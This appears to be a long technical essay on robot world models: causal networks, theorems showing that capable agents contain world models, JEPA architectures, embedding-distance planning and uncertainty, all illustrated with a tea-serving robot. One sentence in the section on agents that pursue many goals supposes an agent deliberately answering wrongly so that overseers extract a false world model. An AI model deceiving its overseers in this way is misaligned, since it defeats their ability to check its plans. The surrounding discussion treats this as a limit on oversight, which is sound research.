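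A robot with a camera also has to work from pixels, in which nobody has labelled the variables. Causal representation learning tries to find both the variables and the arrows between them from such data. Chandler Squires and colleagues, in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2023), studied the simple case in which all relationships are linear, including the one between the hidden variables and the measurements. They proved that one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover the model, and that if even one variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit the data equally well. The tea robot would need separate recordings in which something had changed the crowding, the lighting, the floor and so on, and ordinary logs don't provide these.

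Some newer designs, such as Causal-JEPA, aim at causal structure more indirectly. Causal-JEPA hides whole objects during training so that a network must predict them from the others. In June 2026, Zou still described modern world models as very good at learning statistical regularities but not typically designed to represent causal dependencies explicitly. Engineers therefore usually decide the direction of an arrow in a safety-critical model by judgement or experiment.

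### Agents that adapt to new environments

Causal models are hard to obtain directly, but Richens and Everitt proved that, under certain conditions, capable agents must learn them.

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, to maximise a known utility (similar to a reward). Investigators intervene on the environment, tell the agent which intervention they made, and record the policy it returns. They may set, shift or flip any variable, or choose at random among several such changes. If the agent's policy is optimal after every intervention, the investigators can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for all variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility. If the policy's expected utility falls short of the best possible by at most δ, they can reconstruct an approximation. Its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and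 weak arrows may be missing from the graph. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good policies after such interventions.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects the utility.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise the agent could always give the same answer.
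- Each variable has a finite number of values, and the variables include all common causes, although the agent needn't observe them all.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions, for instance one in which a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Consider a monitor that labels a room "child" or "no child" and scores 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. An investigator wants to know p, the probability that a crowded room contains a child. She covers the monitor's camera and tells it her plan: with probability q she will fill the room with people, and otherwise she will make sure that no child is there. The probability of a child is then q × p. An optimal monitor switches from "no child" to "child" when this probability passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.625,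 p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. (If p is below one half, the investigator combines the crowded room with one that certainly contains a child.) She can repeat the procedure with a room she has emptied. If the probability of a child differs between the two cases, crowding must affect it.

The full proof starts with the direct causes of the utility and works back through the graph. Each switching point gives an equation with one unknown probability, because the investigators have already found the others.

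Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment, and who can't experiment on them. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. Their first assumption, that the agent's decisions don't change its environment, fits a diagnosis but not a robot making tea, whose actions change the room. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version of the result without this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

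The robustness requirement is still very strong, because it covers interventions on every relevant variable. The taxi networks that went wrong after one unexpected turn would not meet it. The theorem does not establish how much causal knowledge an agent needs to cope with only a few kinds of change, although Richens and Everitt expect such an agent to have learned part of the graph.

### Agents that pursue many goals

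In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about agents that face new goals in an unchanged environment. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then the charger, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. They assume that the agent observes the whole state and acts deterministically. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that its transition probabilities stay constant.

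Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can estimate every transition probability in its environment. Their procedure gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose investigators want to know p, the probability that a person steps right when the robot passes on the left. They tell the robot to do one of two things:

- flash a green light, then make ten passes in which the person steps right at most r times
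- flash a red light, then make ten passes in which the person steps right more than r times

A competent robot flashes the light for whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If p is 0.7, the chance of at most six steps to the right is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so the robot chooses red when r is 6 and green when r is 7. The investigators can conclude from this switch alone that p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 passes instead of ten, the switch comes at r = 70 and narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. The investigators need to see only the robot's first action each time, so it doesn't have to make any of the passes. Repeating the procedure for each combination of state, action and next state yields a complete world model.

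A robot that makes some mistakes may switch a little early or late. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.024 at a depth of 1,001. Even an agent that fails 90% of the time must contain an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals, but the same error bound requires about nine times the depth needed at a 10% failure rate.

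The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a pass causes a scald once in 1,000 times, the error bound at a depth of 101 is 0.0047, almost five times the true probability. An agent could satisfy this bound while behaving as if scalds were impossible, or as if they happened once in 200 passes. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the true probability would require an agent competent at goals about 222,000 subgoals deep. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents needn't learn some low-probability transitions, and those may be the most important ones for safety.

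They also proved that no comparable result holds for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but its choices needn't reveal how likely that action is to succeed.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on increasing amounts of random experience, then used a simplified version of the procedure to recover models from them. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The average error of the recovered models still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the goal depth the agent could handle with a low average failure rate. Nayebi later proved a version of the theorem that needs only good average performance and also covers agents that act partly at random.

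Richens and colleagues see a use for this in safety. Overseers of a capable agent may not understand the environment it acts in. If they can extract a world model from the agent, they can use it to check the agent's plans, and the model should become more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. However, the overseers must know that the agent is competent at the goals they use as queries. If the agent deliberately chose the wrong light, the procedure would return a wrong model.

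### Disputes over what the theorems prove

Both papers use "world model" to mean something an outsider can reconstruct from an agent's behaviour. The LessWrong post *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* calls the term misleading, because to say that an agent has a world model is to make a claim about its internal structure, that some part of it represents the environment and the rest uses that part. The theorem concerns only behaviour. An investigator could question a person about health using variables such as sodium intake and blood pressure, then question the same person using diet and life expectancy, and would recover a different causal graph each time. At most one of these graphs could match how the person divides up the subject.

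Another objection in the post is that real agents have to discover changes through their senses, whereas the theorem's agent is told of each intervention directly. One of the paper's authors replied that coping with an unannounced change is strictly harder, so an agent that can do it must have learned at least as much. That reply seems right, but it doesn't address the objection about structure. Richens and colleagues largely concede the structural objection for their own theorem, noting that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

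*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act at random and can't see the whole state. It also shows that the test goals require little of an agent, which can achieve them with the best possible probability by making the right first choice and then moving at random. The agent has to know one transition probability and do some arithmetic, but it doesn't need to know how to navigate. The goals refer to the true state, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent whose sensors showed it nothing could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) recovers a model that predicts what the agent will observe,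 assuming that investigators can reset the environment and repeat a situation.

An agent with a single goal may reveal very little about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers agents that maximise one reward function. The paper's explainer, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, says that an optimal policy picks one action for each state, so with S states and A actions it contains S × log₂A bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of such an environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. A robot that only delivers tea could therefore be excellent at its job without containing a usable model of the room.

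In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the premise that an agent could be competent at every goal. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is a sufficiently deep goal at which the agent fails more often than that. Small weaknesses compound over long sequences of subgoals, just as small prediction errors do over a long rollout.

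Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition. For certified transitions, their error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of the 2025 theorem. For other transitions, a model that fits the agent's behaviour may still be wrong about the environment. The certification algorithm also needs the true transition probability as an input, because it checks the agent's choices against it. Engineers can therefore use it to confirm that a robot knows a risk they have already measured, such as the chance of a spill at walking pace, but not to find one they haven't measured, such as the chance of a spill at a run.

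## Joint-embedding predictive architectures

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to describe the world from raw observations as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts how an action will change that list. Unlike a causal network, it doesn't need someone to choose its variables. LeCun proposed the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and many groups now use it for robots that plan from camera images.

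### The architecture and its loss

Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026) set out the general form in *MA-JEPA*, a paper on teams of agents. It has three networks:

- The context encoder E turns the current observation into an embedding, e_t = E(o_t).
- The target encoder Ē, usually a near-copy of E, does the same for the observation that came next, ē_{t+1} = Ē(o_{t+1}).
- The predictor P takes the current embedding and the action and outputs a prediction, ê_{t+1} = P(e_t, a_t).

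The loss is the distance between the predicted embedding and the target:

L = D(ê_{t+1}, ē_{t+1})

D is usually the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, written ‖ê − ē‖₁, or the sum of the squared differences. Suppose a tea robot's embedding has only two numbers. The current camera image gives (0.2, 0.5), the action is "drive forward", and the predictor outputs (0.6, 0.5). If the next image gives (0.7, 0.4), the sum of absolute differences is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and this loss is computed without any network generating the next image. Real embeddings are much longer, and one robot model described below uses 360,448 numbers per frame.

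Without the action input, the same design can learn from ordinary video. The context is then a clip with some patches missing, and the target is the embedding of the missing patches. A JEPA is a world model in the sense used here only if its predictor takes an action as input.

Most JEPA world models output one embedding for each action. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) proposes a variant that predicts a probability distribution over embeddings instead.

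### The argument against predicting pixels

LeCun argues for the design because most of an image is irrelevant to any decision and much of it is unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, contrasts the path of a moving object with the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. A model trained to predict pixels is penalized for each misplaced blade, so it uses parameters and training time on the grass, whereas a JEPA can leave the grass out of its embedding without penalty.

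Some models, however, do need to learn to reconstruct images. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) removed the image-reconstruction loss from SlotFormer, an earlier model that represents a video as a set of objects. Its accuracy on questions about the videos fell from 79% to 45%. Reconstructing images had apparently forced the model to keep information that the rest of its training did not require.

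The larger problem for safety is that an unpredictable detail can also be important. Suppose one number in the embedding of the next image is +1 if a person has stepped left and −1 if they have stepped right, and nothing in the current image shows which way they will step. The predictor's best output is 0, which always gives a squared error of 1. If the encoder stops recording the direction, the error falls to 0. Minimizing the prediction loss therefore favors an encoder that omits the direction of the step, just as it favors one that omits the grass.

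### Collapse and its remedies

Collapse is the easiest way to make embeddings predictable. If the encoder outputs (0, 0) for every image, the predictor can output (0, 0) for every action, and the loss is zero. Collapse can also be partial. *UniJEPA* (2026) switched off the part of its loss that prevents collapse, and the embeddings shrank to three independent directions and the model could no longer plan.

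One remedy is to update the target encoder slowly. After each training step, its parameters move a small fraction of the way towards the context encoder's. A stop-gradient ensures that the loss adjusts the context encoder and the predictor but never the target encoder directly, so training can't lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. V-JEPA 2 uses this method. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the method doesn't in general minimise any well-defined objective, so there is little theory for predicting when it will work. In experiments for *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, Hu (2026) moved the target encoder 1% of the way at each step. In one of four small environments, an embedding of 32 numbers ended up with an effective rank of 1.6, which means that it effectively used fewer than two of its 32 dimensions.

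Another remedy adds penalties to the loss. A variance penalty rises when one of the numbers in the embedding barely changes across a batch of images. A covariance penalty rises when two of the numbers change together, which stops the encoder from filling the embedding with copies of the same information, such as the room's brightness. VICReg is the best-known version. PLDM, a world model based on VICReg, needed seven loss terms, whose relative weights its developers had to balance. Maes and colleagues found that PLDM's training curves were noisy.

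Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced a simpler penalty, SIGReg, in their 2025 paper on LeJEPA. It pushes the embeddings in a batch towards an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points with the same bell-curve spread in every direction. Testing the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg picks random directions, projects all the embeddings onto each one, and measures how far the resulting numbers depart from a bell curve. Cramér and Wold proved that a cloud with the right shape along every direction has the right shape overall. SIGReg penalizes a collapsed encoder because it puts all its points in one place, which is far from a bell curve along any direction.

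LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues built with this penalty, has a loss of only two terms:

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

Here z is the embedding, Z is the batch of embeddings, and λ is a weight, normally 0.1. The penalty uses 1,024 random directions, but their number hardly matters, so developers only have to tune λ. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It did worse than its rivals in the simplest test environment, where an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that this environment doesn't vary enough to fill a high-dimensional Gaussian.

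Developers can also prevent the embeddings from collapsing by freezing an encoder already trained on a large collection of images or videos and training only the predictor. But the embeddings then can't adapt to the robot's task.

None of these remedies ensures that the embedding contains the right facts. A carpet's pattern differs from home to home, so encoding it helps spread the embeddings out, and it doesn't change while the robot drives, so it is perfectly predictable. An encoder could therefore satisfy both terms of LeWorldModel's loss fairly well by encoding the room and omitting the cup. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) uses the term "physical representation laziness" for failures of this type, in which SIGReg prevents collapse but the encoder omits physical information that planning requires.

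### Planning toward a goal image

A JEPA trained this way has no notion of a task. To give it one, an operator supplies a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup standing on a table. The encoder turns the photograph into a goal embedding z_g, and the planner looks for the sequence of H actions whose predicted final embedding is closest to it:

a* = argmin ‖ẑ_{t+H}(a) − z_g‖₁

Most of these planners search with the cross-entropy method. The planner draws several hundred random action sequences, uses the model to predict where each one ends, and keeps those that end closest to the goal. It then draws new sequences that resemble the ones it kept, and repeats the process several times. The robot carries out the first action or first few actions, takes a new picture and plans again. (LeCun's full design replaces the goal photograph with a separate module that computes costs.)

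The formula compares only the end of the rollout with the goal. Two plans that both end with the cup on the table can get the same score, even if one of them sweeps the arm through the space where a person is standing.

V-JEPA 2-AC, built by Assran and colleagues in 2025, is the best-documented test of this approach on real robots. They first trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, with patches masked and no action data. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection in which people steer a tabletop robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training did not use Droid's success labels. The clips lasted four seconds at four frames per second, and each action was the change in the position, orientation and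 grip of the robot's hand between two frames. The loss was the sum of the one-step prediction error and the error of a two-step rollout.

Assran and colleagues tested the model, without further training, on arms in two labs that didn't appear in Droid. They compared it with Octo, a policy they had trained to imitate the Droid operators. The table gives the average success rates over ten trials in each lab.

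| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The researchers also planned with a version of NVIDIA's video-generation model Cosmos that had been further trained on Droid. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action, and the robot never managed to pick up and place an object. Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action, even though it considered ten times as many action sequences in each round. In the same lab, the robot using it placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. This supports LeCun's argument about wasted capacity, at least for planning under a time limit. But the two models also differed in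 size, design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting embeddings instead of pixels.

The robot had help that these figures don't reflect. For the pick-and-place tasks, it received three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The researchers also had to move the camera by hand to find a position that worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will go. In one test, the correct action was a move of 0.1 along one axis, but the model gave the best score to a move of about 0.05 in the same direction. A planner can tolerate such an error if it corrects its course after every step, but the error is too large for checking how close the arm will come to someone's face. Ten trials are also too few to measure reliability precisely, since six successes out of ten are compatible with a true success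 rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

### What makes the planning work

In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Basile Terver and colleagues tested how the architecture, training and planner affect planning success. Their models were of moderate size at most; the predictor they proposed for Droid has about 229 million parameters. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), their main conclusion is that planning succeeds because the models combine an action input with prediction between embeddings. *LaLa-World* (2026) notes their finding that the best image encoder differs between domains, and reports the same pattern in its own tests. An encoder that works well in a warehouse may therefore work poorly in a kitchen, and engineers would have to repeat any safety tests after changing the encoder.

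The largest test since then is *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, which trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. Using the largest model to plan from a single goal photograph, a real arm grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50%, and picked it up and placed it in 27%. V-JEPA 2-AC had a higher pick-and-place rate, but it was also given the intermediate photographs. π0.5, a leading robot policy that followed text instructions, scored 5%, 0% and 53% on the same tasks, but it was trained differently, and Zholus and colleagues caution against a direct comparison.

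The study's most useful finding for safety is the order in which abilities appeared as training computation increased. In simulation, the models first learned to move the arm, at around 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. They learned to move it while holding an object at about three times that amount, and steering around an obstacle began to improve at around 10²¹. No model could push an object towards a target until about 10²². A developer who tests only whether a robot's arm goes where it should could therefore approve a model that can't yet predict what will happen to the things the arm touches.

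How well the models steered around obstacles also depended on the length of the rollouts used in training. After training with two-step rollouts, larger models often did worse than smaller ones. With ten-step rollouts in the last phase of training, performance rose steadily with computation. Zholus and colleagues also fitted a curve to the prediction error and found that the models were already close to the lowest error the existing data would allow. They therefore expect further progress to require more varied recordings, not just more parameters.

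Smaller models have reached high scores on simulated benchmarks. In Push-T, a disc-shaped agent has to push a T-shaped block into position on a flat surface. *LeWAM* (2026) reports success in 98.7% of trials on Push-T and an average of 91.5% over four tasks. The average dropped to 82.7% when a frozen general-purpose encoder replaced the one trained with the rest of the model. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), whose model gives each object its own part of the embedding, reports 86.1% on a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for a planner built on V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2.

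Distance to the goal is still a serious limit. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) tested three world models on guiding a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. Planning with individual motor commands succeeded only when the goal was one cell away. With longer, learned movements, success rates were 71–90% at one cell and 3–11% at four cells.

### What embedding distance measures

A planner that minimises embedding distance relies on outcomes with nearby embeddings being about equally good, but training does not ensure that they are. V-JEPA 2-AC divides each image into 256 patches and sums the differences across them. Suppose a tipped cup changes two patches by 1 unit each, while a passing cloud changes every patch by 0.05. The cloud then adds 12.8 to the distance, compared with 2 for the cup.

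Two studies from late 2026 suggest that the scores are a weak point. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) examined failed plans on simulated robot tasks and tested whether the planner had overlooked a good action sequence or had found one and scored it badly. If the search were at fault, a human expert's actions should have scored better than everything the planner had considered. But in all 67 failures of one model and all 85 of another, the planner had found actions that scored at least as well as the expert's. A more thorough search would not have helped, and might have found more bad plans with good scores.

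*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) used models built on five encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and 2.1, to rank sets of candidate actions by embedding distance. On Push-T, all five rankings led to worse choices on average than a random ranking, as did four of the five on a set of robot-arm tasks. Each encoder had only one training run, so these results may reflect those particular models more than the encoders. The Push-T result is also hard to reconcile with the high success rates above. The difference may be due to training or to frequent replanning, which lets a robot recover from poor choices but can't undo harm such as a scald.

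Hu's *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (November 2026) identifies the case that matters most for safety, in which a reversible outcome and an irreversible one can have similar embeddings because their images are similar. For example, a cup that slides across a table can look similar to one that tips over, but a robot can push the first cup back and can't put the spilled water back into the second.

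Hu replaces the usual loss with one based on a distance that depends on direction. For two embeddings x and y,

d(x → y) = Σ max(0, y_i − x_i)

so only the numbers that increase on the way from x to y count. Suppose an upright cup has the embedding (3, 1) and the same cup on its side has (1, 1.5). The distance from upright to tipped is 0.5, and the distance back is 2. To learn such embeddings, the encoder receives one moment from a recording and a batch of 256 candidate moments, and has to pick the one that came later in the same recording. It gives each candidate a probability proportional to e^(−d), and training minimises the log loss. States that often follow x end up near it. Because tipped cups never become upright again in the recordings, the distance from tipped to upright grows large without anyone labelling tipping as bad. The loss also prevents collapse, since identical embeddings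 would reduce the encoder to guessing among the 256 candidates. Hu trains the predictor afterwards, on the finished embeddings.

The tests used four simulated worlds shown as 32-by-32-pixel images. A cup could tip over, an agent could walk off a cliff, a box could get stuck against a wall (as in the puzzle game Sokoban), and a balanced pole could fall. Each model learned from 50,000 random actions. Hu scored each step's danger by the distance back or, for the other methods, by the ordinary distance between the embeddings before and after the step. The table shows the probability that an irreversible step got a higher danger score than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance level.

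| Training method | Cup | Cliff | Sokoban | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly updated target encoder | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Variance and covariance penalties | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| SIGReg, as in LeWorldModel | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Sense | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The target encoder did well in three of the four worlds, so Hu's claim that the existing methods leave distances without meaning is too strong in its case. But the encoder ranked the falling pole almost exactly backwards, and its planner reached nearby goals in only 11% of trials in Cliff.

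Most methods, including LeWorldModel's, planned well when the goal was three steps away. But when the goal in Cup was 40 steps away, the three older methods failed in 38–52% of trials, mostly by tipping the cup, while Sense failed in none. Hu then replaced the learned predictor with the true physics, so that every prediction was correct. The SIGReg model still failed in 54% of trials, and the model with variance and covariance penalties failed in 46%. Better prediction would not have prevented these failures, because the planner was minimising the wrong distance.

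It is uncertain how well this would carry over to real robots. A hard push tipped Hu's cup 80% of the time, so the random recordings contained many tipped cups, whereas careful operators tip very few. If someone in the recordings picks up a fallen cup and refills it, tipping will look reversible. Even in these small worlds, Sense let the pole fall in 22% of trials with the most distant goals. Sense gives a planner a useful warning about steps that can't be undone, but someone still has to specify which of them are unacceptable, since some irreversible steps, such as pouring the tea, are the robot's job.

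### Causal-JEPA and real interventions

Causal-JEPA is meant to improve the predictor's model of how objects affect one another. A frozen encoder first divides each frame into slots, ideally one per object. During training, the program hides some objects for almost the whole clip, leaving only their first appearance to identify them. The predictor has to infer the hidden objects' movements from the other objects, and predict the future of all of them. Extending each object's earlier motion isn't enough. If a hidden ball hit another object and changed course, for example, the predictor has to infer the change from the other object's movement.

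Nam and colleagues tested this on CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Some questions are counterfactual, such as what would have happened if one object had been absent. Hiding four objects during training raised accuracy on these questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different encoder, hiding two objects raised it from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%. On Push-T, hiding one object raised planning success from 76% to 88.7%. DINO-WM reached 91.3%, but it uses about a hundred times as many numbers per frame and took more than eight times as long to plan.

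These are real gains in predicting interactions, but hiding an object is not an intervention in the causal-network sense, because the object still did whatever it did in the recording. In the delivery logs described earlier, 90% of slow trips went through a crowd because operators drove slowly mainly in crowded rooms. If the program hides the people, the predictor will learn to infer a crowd from a slow robot. That inference helps it fill in the missing people but would mislead a robot choosing its speed, since slowing down doesn't create a crowd. Nam and colleagues don't claim to identify causes, and they acknowledge that the objects their predictor relies on may merely share a hidden cause with the one it predicts.

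In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) train on actual interventions instead. They save the complete state of a simulator and run it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Everything else is identical, including the random numbers, so any difference between the two futures is an effect of the action. The model learns to predict both futures and the difference between their embeddings.

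On the same object slots that Causal-JEPA uses for Push-T, this method reduced the error in predicted effects by 12% compared with hiding objects. The model trained by hiding objects was no better than chance at predicting what would respond to an action. In another experiment, Resani and Shi gave two copies of a LeWorldModel the same pairs of futures but required only one copy to predict the differences between the futures. That copy's error on the effects of actions was 28% lower than the other's. In a different environment, however, models trained from scratch in this way predicted the futures themselves about 50% less accurately, though fine-tuning an existing model avoided this. A planner that used the method did not succeed more often than the original.

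The method also needs a simulator, because a real robot can't return to exactly the same moment and act differently. Causal-JEPA can learn from ordinary recordings, but its results are not evidence that it will predict correctly when a planner acts for different reasons than the people who made the recordings.

### Reading hazards from embeddings

Researchers usually check whether a predicted embedding contains a spill with a probe, a small network trained on labelled examples to extract one fact from the embedding. Maes and colleagues trained probes on LeWorldModel's 192-number embeddings of Push-T. The probes' outputs had correlations of at least 0.998 with the true positions of the agent and the block. For the block's angle, the correlation was 0.99, or 0.90 when the probe could only take a weighted sum of the numbers.

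So an embedding can hold precise physical information that the encoder wasn't explicitly trained to keep. But Push-T has only one agent and one block on an empty surface, and both are central to everything that happens, so the result doesn't show that a probe could find a child's hand in a cluttered kitchen. A probe also needs labelled examples of its target, and these are scarce for dangerous events.

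A successful probe doesn't make the planner safe either, because the planner uses the distance over the whole embedding, not the probe's output. Resani and Shi found that two directions in the embedding of one of their models accounted for about 99.8% of the error in predicted physical effects. A general penalty had made the embedding more stable overall but left more error in those two directions. An engineer could likewise reduce the average prediction error without improving the predicted position of the cup.

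Researchers can also train a decoder that turns embeddings back into images. In a robot-arm task, Maes and colleagues' decoder recovered the general layout of the scene but not fine details such as the angle of the robot's hand. RoboJEPA's decoder produces much more convincing video, partly because it invents details missing from the embedding. The encoder processes only one frame in four, and the decoder generates the three in between. Zholus and colleagues use the decoder only for illustration. A safety inspector watching such a video couldn't tell whether a cup stayed upright because the world model predicted it or because cups in the decoder's training data usually do.

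Another signal is surprise, the gap between the predicted embedding and the embedding of the next observation. LeWorldModel's surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place. When an object suddenly changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. This is fine when colour is irrelevant, but a monitor that relies on surprise could miss a warning light turning red. Surprise can also be measured only after an action, so it can be used to stop a robot from continuing but not to reject the action that caused the problem.

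The most direct way to make a hazard readable from the embedding is to require it during training. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a loss that ties the embeddings to the measured positions and movements of the robot and the objects. On all four benchmarks, planning was better with this loss than without it. A similar loss could tie part of a tea robot's embedding to the tilt of the cup or the distance to the nearest person. Engineers would have to choose and measure the important variables, much as they do for a causal network. They would also need the right sensors, since an ordinary camera image doesn't show how hot the tea is.

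## Why one predicted future is not enough when outcomes are random

Most of the JEPA world models described above output a single predicted embedding for each action. That is enough when an action can have only one result. But when people are nearby, the same action in what looks like the same situation can end in different ways. A single prediction then has to either blend these outcomes or leave out all but one.

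### Four sources of apparent randomness

The tea robot may be unable to predict an outcome for any of these reasons:

| Source | Example | What would make it predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Tea splashes over the rim on one bump and not on the next | Nothing practical |
| Hidden facts | A child may be sitting behind the sofa | A second camera |
| Other people's choices | A person steps left or right | Sometimes a cue, such as where they are looking |
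| The model's ignorance | No recording shows the robot carrying tea at a run | A trial at a run |

Researchers usually sort uncertainty into two types. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance or from facts that the model's inputs don't show, and more recordings of the same kind won't remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, and more data can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but could look up the second in a dictionary.

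A predicted probability doesn't show which type of uncertainty lies behind it. Suppose training has left a model with two equally plausible hypotheses about the person in the robot's path. If both hypotheses give a 50% chance of a step to the right, the model predicts 50%, and its uncertainty is all aleatoric. If under one hypothesis this person always steps right, and under the other always left, the model also predicts 50%. But now the uncertainty is all epistemic, and seeing the person step aside once would remove it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives the standard way to divide the total, which in words is:

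total uncertainty = average uncertainty if the right hypothesis were known + information gained by learning which hypothesis is right

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic uncertainty. A fair coin has 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it aleatoric. If the two hypotheses give probabilities of 90% and 10%, the total is also 1 bit, but 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 bits are epistemic.

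Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the difference between uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from randomness may not matter to an agent that has to decide immediately. It does matter to an agent that can wait or gather information. Engineers can reduce the robot's uncertainty about running by testing it with cold water, but those tests won't show which way a particular person is about to step.

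The boundary between the types also depends on the model. If the robot's camera shows only the person's back, uncertainty about the direction of the step may be purely aleatoric. If a second camera shows their eyes and feet, some of that uncertainty becomes epistemic, because a model with enough recordings could learn to use those cues. Researchers disagree about whether the error left by a model too simple to fit its data is aleatoric. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one school that says it is, because more data wouldn't help that model, and another that says it isn't, because a better type of model would remove the error.

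Young proves that defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes can fail. In Young's construction, all the training examples come from one setting, and the outcome in a second setting depends on a fact that those examples give no information about. More examples from the first setting never reduce the uncertainty about the second, but a single example from the second removes it. Carrying tea at a run is close to this case, because recordings made at walking pace give little information about it. If a small share of the recordings comes from the second setting, the number of recordings needed is inversely proportional to that share. If one trip in 10,000 is a run, engineers would need on the order of 10,000 trips before the data helped much.

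Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ. Young shows that this method can also mislead. One kind of training makes the networks agree even though the uncertainty remains, while another makes their disagreement reflect the random numbers that training started from.

### The average of two futures

Suppose a person stands in the middle of a corridor, at position 0, and is about to step one metre to the left (−1) or to the right (+1) with equal probability. A model that predicts a single position ŷ and trains on squared error has an expected loss of

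½(−1 − ŷ)² + ½(1 − ŷ)² = 1 + ŷ²

This is lowest at ŷ = 0, so the model learns to predict that the person will be in the middle, where nobody will stand.

The same reasoning applies to any outcome Y and any information x that the model receives. Let m be the conditional mean, E[Y | x], which is the average of all the outcomes that could follow x, weighted by their probabilities. Then

E[(Y − ŷ)² | x] = E[(Y − m)² | x] + (m − ŷ)²

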